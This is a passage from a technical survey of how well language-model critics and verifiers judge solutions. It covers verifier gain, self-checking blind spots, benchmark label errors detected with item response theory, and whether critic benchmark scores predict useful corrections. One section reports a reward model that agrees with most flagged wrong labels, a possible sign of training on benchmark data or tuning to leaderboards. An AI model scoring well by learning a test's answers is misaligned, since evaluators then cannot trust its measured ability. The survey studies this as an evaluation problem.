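verifier gain = (share of accepted solutions that are correct) − (share of all solutions that are correct).

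The gain is the improvement that would come from sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. The table applies both ideas to all 200 Hard2Verify solutions, counting a solution as accepted if the verifier approves every step. Its figures are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Verifier | Steps judged correctly | Margin over approving everything | Accepted solutions that are correct | Verifier gain |
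|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 30 | 36 of 46 (78%) | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 26 | 34 of 49 (69%) | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 17 | 41 of 106 (39%) | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 3 | 41 of 173 (24%) | 3 |
| *Approves everything* | 58% | 0 | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0 |

All four verifiers beat the 58% solve rate, including Llama, which approves about nine in ten wrong steps. Measured by verifier gain, GPT-5 and Gemini are useful checkers, but most of the solutions Claude accepts are still wrong. Pandit and colleagues note that the verifiers' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, and suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This is in tension with their hope for weaker verifiers.

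### Models checking their own work

On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching its own errors than any other model's. It also approved more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%), so it was more lenient with its own work whether the steps were right or wrong. But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so a bias towards its own work can't fully explain Gemini's results.

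Lu and colleagues tested self-checking on a larger scale, with 37 open models and nine tasks. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models more often accepted wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Reasoning training made models more likely to approve their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other families.

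Another possible explanation for the small gain from self-checking, which Lu and colleagues raise, is that reasoning models have already checked their work before they answer, leaving fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

Verifier gain also depends on the solver. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 25 points if the solver is right half the time, but by only 6 if it is right 90% of the time, because there are fewer errors to remove. A strong model that checks its own answers has a strong solver, while the models it checks from other families are often weaker. Part of the advantage of checking across families could therefore come from weaker solvers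 rather than from a difference in how the verifier judges their answers.

A more direct test is to change only who appears to have made the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows models the same error either as someone else's or as part of their own output. Many correct it only when it appears to be someone else's. The resulting "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. This suggests that the models could recognise most of these errors but didn't check for them. A critic is already prompted to check the solution, so its blind spot should be smaller.

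Explicitly asking a model to check a solution doesn't remove the problem on harder material. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open research problems that first used one model as both prover and verifier, in separate calls. The model often passed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the verification stage was made more independent. The paper reports this as experience from development and gives no error rates.

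### Stronger generators and weaker critics

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 models as generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and language-reasoning problems. The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the study used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

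They attribute the drop to the kind of error each generator makes. Weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. They label solutions by checking only the final answer against the answer key, so some of a strong generator's "errors" could instead be mistakes in the key.

Problem difficulty mainly affects accuracy on correct solutions. Verifiers often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, which makes checking no easier than solving. On hard problems they get their own answer wrong, and such mistakes were involved in 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions in the hard group.

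These results are discouraging for using weak critics to supervise strong generators. When the generator was strong, Qwen2.5-7B was almost as useful a verifier as GPT-4o, but only because neither helped much, with filtering raising accuracy by at most about ten points. Verification helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy maths problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

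Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, are more optimistic. They tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, with correct and flawed proofs weighted equally, accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call this gap small, but Qwen's error rate is almost twice Gemini's (23.4% against 12.3%). Most of the difference came from the small models accepting flawed proofs.

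Their examples show how this happens. gpt-oss-120B sometimes repeated a proof's invalid inference as though confirming it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and then credited the proof with it. One of their prompts makes use of this second behavior by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial.

In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, gpt-oss-120B found the right error with at least one of 12 specialised prompts. This overstates its ability as a verifier, because the search for prompts used the same proofs, and some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. A second set of prompts was designed to balance missed errors against wrongly rejected proofs. With this set, the model is called 12 times per proof, and the proof is accepted if at least eight calls approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%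 on one of the three datasets, about level with the leading models. Weaker critics can therefore check difficult proofs better than a single call suggests, but they need many more calls to do so.

### Training a model to verify itself

If solving and checking were the same skill, training one should improve the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version was rewarded for solving maths problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. The training for judging used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

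The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, and accuracy at judging solutions by a different model.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

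Training to verify made the models about as good at solving as training to solve did. The 7-billion-parameter model also needed only about a quarter as many tokens per solution. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification. The table supports this for the two smaller models, but the largest gained 4.4 points at judging from training to solve and 5.0 from training to verify. The models were also judging another model's solutions, so the scores don't directly measure self-verification.

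The results don't show that checking is easier than solving. The rewards depended on final answers, so a model could earn them by solving the problem again and comparing answers. That might be why learning to verify made it better at solving problems.

### A measure that would settle the question

The studies agree that better solvers are usually better critics, and that weak critics fail mostly by accepting errors. They also largely agree that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch, although the errors of GPT-5, the best solver on Hard2Verify, were not the hardest to catch.

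The benchmarks disagree about which tasks are easier to check than to solve. In code, CriticBench puts critique ahead of generation, while JudgeBench puts it well behind. CriticBench's inflated F1 and JudgeBench's two-order rule could account for much of that difference. Lu and colleagues find larger gains from checking in maths, sudoku and logic than in factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Yet Davidson and colleagues, who taught models invented facts, found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. This is good evidence of a gap, because verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. But it concerns recognising a fact after limited exposure, not following an argument. The models also often accepted both versions as true when the researchers replaced a fact with a new one.

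A better test would give the critic right and wrong solutions from a stronger generator, on problems the critic can't solve, and report its accuracy on each kind of solution. Approving everything, rejecting everything and guessing all make the two accuracies add up to 100% on average. If the sum is clearly higher, the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones without being able to produce a right one. Verifier gain would then show how much that ability helps with a particular generator.

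*Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses a related correlation between whether a model solves a question and whether it correctly judges an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer is right. Without this control, a lenient judge would seem to judge better on questions it can solve, because those questions tend to be easy and most answers to easy questions are right.

Zhou and colleagues report the closest existing results for hard problems, although they define difficulty by the average success of all 15 models rather than by each verifier's own success. On hard maths problems, the mean of the two accuracies levelled off at around 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems. On hard language-reasoning problems, the mean was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. For those models, checking a solution to a hard maths problem was somewhat easier than solving it, but not by enough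 to make a single verdict reliable.

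## Errors in the benchmarks' own labels

The scores in the previous sections assume that each benchmark's labels are right. If some are wrong, a critic loses credit whenever it gives the right reply to one of those items. Suppose a share *e* of the labels in a pairwise test is wrong, and a judge picks the truly better response with probability *a*, regardless of whether the label is right. Its measured score is

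*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a judge that is right 60% of the time scores 59%. Wrong labels account for only 3 of the 41 points it loses. A judge that is right 98% of the time scores about 93%, and wrong labels account for nearly 5 of the 7 points it loses. A perfect judge scores 95%, so the benchmark can't measure any improvement beyond that.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 cases from three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to mistakes in the benchmark or its grading program and only four to the models. On two of the three benchmarks, most of the mistakes were in the grading program rather than the questions. After the experts removed flawed questions and fixed the grading, average scores rose by 46 points. The models in this audit were solving problems rather than judging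 solutions, but several critic benchmarks get their labels from the same kind of answer keys and grading programs.

### Finding bad labels from the pattern of answers

Experts would need years to recheck every item in the common benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead use patterns in models' answers to look for wrong labels. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four of these test whether a model can pick the best response: JudgeBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of GSM8K and MATH.

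Item response theory, first developed to measure human ability, uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and properties of each question, such as its difficulty. A question that only the best students get right is hard, but if the best students get it wrong more often than the weak ones, the answer key is probably wrong.

Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item. The probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label is

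P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameters have these meanings:

- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- *a* sets how steep the curve is.
- *c* is the rate at which very weak models agree with the label, often about 50% when there are two choices.
- *d* is the rate at which an arbitrarily strong model would agree.

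For a correct label, *d* should be close to 1, even if the item is so hard that few current models get it right. For a wrong label, it should be low. The audit fits each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and lets the other three parameters take their best values each time. The first curve rises with ability and the second falls. The indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's actual answer, averaged over the models. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better, so the label is suspect.

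Here is an invented example with five models. To keep it short, it compares one rising and one falling curve, both with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, instead of searching for the best curve of each kind.

| Ability θ | The model's answer | Probability of that answer, rising curve | Probability of that answer, falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Agrees with the label | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| −1 | Disagrees | 0.37 | 0.63 |
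| 0 | Agrees | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Disagrees | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Disagrees | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| All five answers | | 0.0012 | 0.057 |

The falling curve makes this set of answers about 46 times as likely, so Δℓ is ln(46)/5, or about 0.77. Real items usually have much lower values, but with 114 models, even a Δℓ of 0.1 means the falling curve makes the answers about 90,000 times as likely.

The method is slightly circular because it uses the labels to estimate the models' abilities, then uses those abilities to test the labels. Land and Bikel reduce this problem by estimating ability only from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly agree with the label more often than weaker ones do. They then hold these estimates fixed when testing all the items.

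The audit sets aside items on which every generative model gives the same answer, because they contain no pattern to fit. All the models rejected the label on 27 of these items. Land and Bikel checked those 27 by hand and found that 22 had wrong labels and 5 had no clear best answer.

### How many labels look wrong

The audit flags 874 of the 19,164 items it fitted. About 81% of the flagged items are mislabelled or subjective (either response could reasonably count as better), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. When subjective items are left out of the ranking, 95% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ have wrong labels.

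Ranking items by how often the ten best models disagree with the label is much simpler and works nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200 and 79% over the first 874. Most of the evidence therefore comes from this disagreement, and the curve fitting makes the ranking somewhat more accurate.

Both methods also miss many bad items. If the 3% rate holds for all the unflagged items in the fit, roughly 550 of them are bad, compared with about 710 of the flagged items.

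The shares vary widely between benchmarks:

| Subset | Items fitted | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| JudgeBench, maths | 41 | 3 | 7% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| RM-Bench, hard chat | 349 | 112 | 32% |
| RM-Bench, hard maths | 1,385 | 35 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 112 | 23 | 21% |
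| GSM8K, multiple-choice version | 1,296 | 5 | under 1% |

### The ceiling on JudgeBench

The audit starts from only 249 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and Land and Bikel don't explain why. More than half of the 101 missing pairs are in the knowledge category. Their filters for ties and unanimous answers don't explain the gap, since they come later and remove only eight more pairs. GPQA Diamond also shrinks, from 198 questions to 165, so a general data-preparation step may be the cause. The missing pairs could have a higher or lower error rate than the rest.

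The audit's overall rates give a rough estimate of the highest meaningful score on the 241 pairs in the fit. If 81% of the 21 flagged pairs and 3% of the other 220 are bad, there are about 24 bad pairs, or one in ten. A perfect judge would lose every pair with a wrong label and about half of the pairs with no best answer, so it would score between 90% and 95%, depending on how many bad pairs are of each kind. Counting as bad only the 12 pairs with Δℓ above 0.05, which Land and Bikel reviewed by hand, raises the range to between 95% and 97.5%.

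Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7%) and GPT-5.6 (93.1%) already score about that high. A judge that scores higher might be better, or it might just agree with more of the wrong labels.

Results in the knowledge category suggest that some flags are wrong. If all 14 flagged pairs in that category had wrong labels, a judge that was always right would score 86% on the full category, but Opus scored 94%. Either some of the 14 labels are correct or debatable, or Opus agrees with some wrong ones.

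### Three sources of bad labels

**Mechanical labelling rules** are the most common source of label errors. In one JudgeBench pair, both responses find the correct sum, 14, which is option E. The question also asks for the letter to be repeated five times. One response gives no letter and the other writes E eight times, but the label treats the first as right and the second as wrong. In a coding pair, the rejected program uses a faster method than the preferred one, but it failed because the testing system didn't have a software package it needed.

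RM-Bench's hard chat items pair a very short version of the better response with an elaborate version of the worse one, and the shortening sometimes removes the substance. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The preferred response only restates the task in a single sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. A judge that correctly picks the program may appear biased towards longer answers.

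Errors in source datasets can pass through several benchmarks. One MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve *y* = 180 − *x*²/45 before it hits the ground. The answer is 209.1 metres, which is one of the ten options, but the key gives 198.7. Land and Bikel trace the mistake to MMLU-Pro's conversion of a textbook problem into a multiple-choice question. JudgeBench uses the same key. Its pair for this question contains one response that chose 198.7 and another that chose 202.7, so a judge that solves the problem finds both wrong. The GPT-4o-mini check that Tan and colleagues added doesn't correct wrong keys.

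GSM8K has similar mistakes. In one question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. They eat 240 in total, but the answer key gives 150. GSM8K is also a source for CriticBench and ProcessBench. Such errors probably affect their GSM8K scores very little, since the audit flagged under 1% of the GSM8K items it checked, and people reviewed at least some of the labels in both benchmarks.

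**Questions with no single best answer** make up much of the rest. One JudgeBench pair is about the most common way a virus kills a cell. The original question had four options, and the answer key said that the virus makes the cell destroy itself. MMLU-Pro added more options, including that the virus multiplies until the cell bursts, an answer textbooks also support. Another pair is about the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The answer labeled correct is a complex number, though the usual answer is "undefined" if only real numbers are allowed.

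JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which probably raises the share of ambiguous ones, because a model is likely to alternate between two defensible options. If 3% of the MMLU-Pro questions were ambiguous, and GPT-4o gave mixed answers to 80% of these and 25% of the others (about its overall rate), the filter would triple the ambiguous share to 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds a similar effect in image benchmarks, where keeping only the items that models fail raises the share of wrong labels. Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of RankJudge pairs in response to the same problem.

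### Using models to check the labels

The audit's precision figures depend on another model, GPT-5.4, which judged whether each label was right after reading up to three models' arguments for the label and up to three for the leading alternative. Land and Bikel reviewed the items above the stricter threshold by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when "subjective" would have been a better verdict.

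GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models whose answers the audit used. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of items and left the precision in the top 100 at 98%. But this doesn't rule out mistakes that many models share. If weak models guess and strong models all give the same wrong answer, accuracy falls as models get stronger, just as it does when the label is wrong. Land and Bikel think this happened on GPQA Diamond, where the method flagged six of the 165 questions. They assumed that all of its labels were correct, because experts had written and validated the questions.

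The choice of model can also change how many errors an audit finds. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 191 of 450 suspicious test pairs had errors. At least two of three models confirmed 118 of these, and all three confirmed only 38. The three differed mainly in how strict their standards were for calling a label wrong.

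Human experts can settle such cases, and audits like these reduce the number they need to read. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses response patterns and a first review by a language model to direct experts to suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed.

Land and Bikel have published their list of suspect items, so researchers can score a judge with and without them. However, removing these items will tend to raise the strongest models' scores, because the items were flagged when those models disagreed with the label. If strong models share a mistake, removing the items hides it. It would be safer to have experts recheck the items and correct any wrong labels.

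### When experts disagree

Human experts labeled ProcessBench, but they often disagreed, so Zheng and colleagues sometimes needed a fourth or fifth annotator. The second and third columns below show how often the first three annotators agreed, in percent. The last three columns, calculated from the published agreement rates, show how the average annotator would score against the final labels.

| Subset | First three agreed, flawed items | First three agreed, correct items | Average annotator, flawed items | Average annotator, correct items | Balanced F1 |
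|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 | 90 | 99 | 94 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 | 87 | 97 | 92 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 | 83 | 94 | 88 |

The first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Some disagreement is expected, because two annotators who both reject a solution can still place the error at different steps. The published rates don't show how often annotators disagreed about whether a solution was flawed at all.

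These figures also leave out the discarded solutions, about 30% of the total. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of solutions.

The average annotator would score about 91 on ProcessBench. This figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label, the annotators had reference solutions, and the benchmark excludes the most disputed items. A new expert would probably score lower, perhaps close to the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. Small differences between critics scoring near 90 may therefore reflect which side they take on debatable steps.

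Discarding disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test less like real use. Subtle errors, gaps that some mathematicians would accept and badly written arguments are more likely to divide annotators. A critic may therefore do worse on a random sample of model output than on the solutions that remain. The discards also add uncertainty to the finding that 51.8% of Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain an error, since the share could be higher or lower among the disputed ones.

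Zheng and colleagues also discarded solutions whose final answer didn't match the reference answer but in which annotators found no error. These were under 1% of cases, mostly olympiad-level problems. This rule removes some items with a wrong reference answer, but it misses any where annotators trusted that answer and marked a correct step as an error to explain the mismatch.

For LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues also had their three annotators write down why a step was wrong. In disputed cases, the annotators saw one another's labels and reasons before deciding again. This can correct an oversight, though it may also lead annotators to defer to a confident colleague. The discard rate was about 15%, half that of ProcessBench, but LSR-Ben requires only two of three annotators to agree, so the lower rate doesn't show that its labels are more reliable.

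### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

Wrong labels can help detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's items or on data derived from them. A good judge that has never seen the benchmark should usually disagree with a wrong label, whereas one that has learned the labels will agree with it.

Land and Bikel found one reward model that fits this pattern. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It is also one of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench 2's public leaderboard. Reward models showed no such tendency on the multiple-choice tests.

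Accidental contamination could explain the result, since Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference data, which overlap with these benchmarks' sources. Its developers may also have chosen data or model versions that did well on public benchmarks. Or the model might have learned the same habits that produced the wrong labels, such as a preference for a certain kind of refusal. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than proof.

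Whatever the cause, the effect on scores can be large. On RM-Bench's hard chat items, where the audit flags about a third of the labels, a 40-point difference between two judges in agreement with the flagged labels would shift their relative scores by around ten points. A judge that had learned the wrong labels could therefore rank well above a better judge.

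## Whether benchmark scores predict useful criticism

Benchmarks measure how often a critic is right about a fixed set of solutions, but people use critics to correct answers, choose among them or train models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. Similar gaps appear in all three uses.

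### Correcting an answer

In CriticBench's correction task, a model reads an existing response and its own critique of it, then writes a new answer. Since 48.4% of the original responses are correct, a model that changed nothing would score 48.4%. Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which models rewrote only the responses that really were wrong, so the score couldn't fall. These are some of the 2024 results, in percent:

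| Model | Answering afresh | Correcting, with worked examples | Correcting only the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7b | 58.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 51.5 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | 39.6 | 42.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7b chat | 34.2 | 38.5 | 51.9 |

Eleven of the 15 models made the responses worse overall, because they introduced more wrong answers than they corrected. GPT-4 improved the responses by more than 21 points but still scored four points lower than when it answered the questions itself.

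When GPT-4 knew which responses were wrong, it repaired 51% of them, but it could probably have done at least as well without seeing the responses. It scored 74.3% when it answered all the questions afresh, so it must have been right on at least 50% of the questions with wrong responses, and more if it missed any question that the original response got right. If it missed 5% of those, replacing each wrong response with a fresh answer would have given an overall score of about 77%. The evidence is clearer for GPT-3.5, which repaired 25% of the wrong responses, though its fresh answers must have been right on at least 28% of the same questions. Lin and colleagues think that wrong responses mislead the models that try to correct them.

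Critique scores only roughly predicted how well models corrected answers. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b chat both had a critique F1 of 59.9 with worked examples, but GPT-3.5's corrections raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while LLaMA's lowered it by 3.5.

Some evidence suggests that better critiques lead to better corrections. Lan and colleagues gave two models critiques from different sources and compared the resulting corrections on tasks with checkable answers. Llama-2-70B's correction score was 5.3 with its own critiques, 12.5 with InternLM2-20B's and 42.3 with human ones. The models could make many of the corrections when given a good explanation of the error, although a human critique may also give away part of the answer. CriticEval rated InternLM2's critiques 7.53 and the human ones 8.00, so its ratings ranked the two sources correctly but greatly understated how much more useful the human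 critiques were.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) score a critique only by the correction it leads to. They first had people assess critiques written for CriticBench. These graders rated 32% of the critiques with a right verdict as low quality and 78% of those with a wrong verdict as high quality, so in this sample a right verdict did not indicate a good critique.

RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, about half of them correct. When several models had failed a question, the researchers took the wrong solution from the strongest of them, and they took correct solutions from the weakest model that succeeded. The critic writes its analysis and a corrected solution in one reply. In a second test, it does the same with its own solutions. The results are in percent, averaged over the eight datasets:

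| Critic | Answering afresh | Correcting its own solutions | Correcting other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All six models improved other models' solutions, about 50% of which were correct at the start, but only o1-mini and Mistral Large did better this way than by answering from scratch. Only o1-mini improved its own solutions, which Tang and colleagues treat as a sign that reasoning models are better critics. However, o1-mini's original answers were unusually poor on two datasets. It scored 68% on ARC, a set of school science questions on which every other model scored at least 86%, and 20% on College Math, where the others scored at least 40%. Its largest gains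 from self-critique were on these two datasets, and on the other six its score fell by 2.9 points on average. The critique step may have fixed badly formatted answers more than bad reasoning.

Separate judges haven't done better. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, which measures how much ten judge models improve other models' output. In its correction task, a generator can revise an answer up to nine times in response to a judge's critiques, and the judge then picks the best version. None of the judges that write critiques beat both of the simpler alternatives, keeping the generator's first answer or picking from ten independent ones. On average, their results were up to 6% worse than the better alternative. The researchers read over 100 of the revisions. They found that judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and asked for style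 changes to correct answers, which made some of those answers wrong.

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and training can improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. In 2026, Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had small Qwen2.5 models continue the solutions. The models trained to verify their own answers recovered much more often than those trained to solve problems.

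### The same critic with fewer errors to find

Correction also depends on how many of the solutions are wrong to begin with. Suppose a critic catches 80% of flawed solutions and approves 90% of correct ones. Its balanced F1 is 84.7 however many of the solutions are flawed. But if *f* is the share of flawed solutions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rejected solution really is flawed:

P(flawed | rejected) = 0.8*f* / (0.8*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*)).

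For 1,000 solutions, this works out as follows:

| | 50% flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions rejected | 400 | 40 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 89% | 30% |
| Flawed solutions approved | 100 | 10 |
| Share of approved solutions that are flawed | 18% | 1.2% |

On a balanced benchmark, nearly nine in ten of this critic's objections are right, but when it checks a generator that is right 95% of the time, seven in ten of its objections are false alarms. Its approvals are right more often with this generator, mainly because more of the solutions are correct.

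Suppose the generator rewrites every rejected solution, repairing 40% of the flawed ones and spoiling 20% of the correct ones. If 50% of all solutions are flawed, it repairs 160 and spoils 10. If 5% are flawed, it repairs 16 and spoils 19, so using the critic leaves three fewer correct solutions.

In RealCritic's GSM8K tests, GPT-4o raised the accuracy of other models' solutions from 50% to 84.6% but lowered the accuracy of its own from 94.9% to 93.4%. Its own solutions had fewer errors to fix, but that may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o may also be worse at detecting its own mistakes.

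### Choosing the best of several answers

A simpler way to use a critic is best-of-N sampling. A generator answers the same question N times, the critic scores each answer, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The critic doesn't rewrite answers, so it can't make a right answer wrong, though it can still pick a wrong one. Accuracy can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one of the N answers is right. A majority vote among the N answers is a good baseline and needs no critic.

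Zhang and colleagues compared best-of-8 results with ProcessBench scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered each question from seven mathematics and science datasets eight times. A majority vote got 66.2% right, and a perfect critic would have got 74.7%. The first four rows of the table are the PRMs from the team's comparison of step labels.

| Critic | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
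| PRM, Math-Shepherd's estimates | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| PRM, the team's own estimates | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, a language model's verdicts | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| PRM, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which scores whole answers | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best of the first four at finding errors, but the one trained on the team's own estimates was better at choosing answers. However, the differences in the middle column are small, and all four scored below the majority vote. The mismatch is clearer for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which scored half as much as the best PRM on ProcessBench but came within half a point of it at choosing answers.

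The two tests reward different things. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so a PRM gains nothing by rejecting a right answer with a faulty derivation, and scores lower if it then picks a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues also found that several open PRMs had shifted towards judging final answers rather than steps. In more than 40% of responses, these PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer. The team rated each response by multiplying its step scores, so the last step's score could largely determine which response the PRM picked.

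The method of combining step scores can change the result. PRMs trained on estimated step labels did better when only the last step's score counted, while those trained on human labels or a model's verdicts did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

Across the twelve reward models in the study that have both scores, the correlation is about 0.70, calculated from the published results. Without the two PRMs that the team released, it falls to about 0.3. ProcessBench scores can therefore identify a very good PRM but are a poor guide to choosing among the rest. Extra step supervision doesn't guarantee better choices either. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the paper's own PRM slightly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at best-of-N on average, although the Qwen model was trained with additional large-scale step supervision.

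Pairwise tests have a similar problem. In JETTS's selection task, a judge compares every pair among ten answers from one generator, and the answer that wins the most comparisons is submitted. The score is

*h* = (judge's result − result of the greedy answer) / (best possible result − result of the greedy answer).

On JETTS, a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that does no better than the generator's greedy answer scores 0. Skywork's two critics are about four points apart on RewardBench, but on JETTS the smaller scored 0.039 and the larger 0.177. If the greedy answers were right 60% of the time and a perfect choice would reach 80%, the smaller critic would raise accuracy to 60.8% and the larger to 63.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier for small judges because the responses in each pair come from different generators, so differences in style can indicate which one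 is better.

The benefit also depended on the task and the generator. Judges helped most on instruction-following tasks, helped less on mathematics, and usually hurt results on code. In mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the generator made results worse on average. No judge reliably beat a majority vote on GSM8K or MATH, though two with 70 billion parameters beat it for some weaker generators.

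Chen and colleagues combined the vote with the model's verdicts on its own answers. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%, a gain of six questions, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to verify. It lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% for the same model trained only to solve problems.

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a model selects answers comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question, with questions from seven datasets covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Models' average benchmark scores and average results on this task had a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that models with higher scores tend to give larger best-of-N gains in mathematics and code. Both benchmarks resemble the selection task, since the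 critic only has to rank complete answers. The 113 models also ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few leading models.

### Searching for the critic's blind spots

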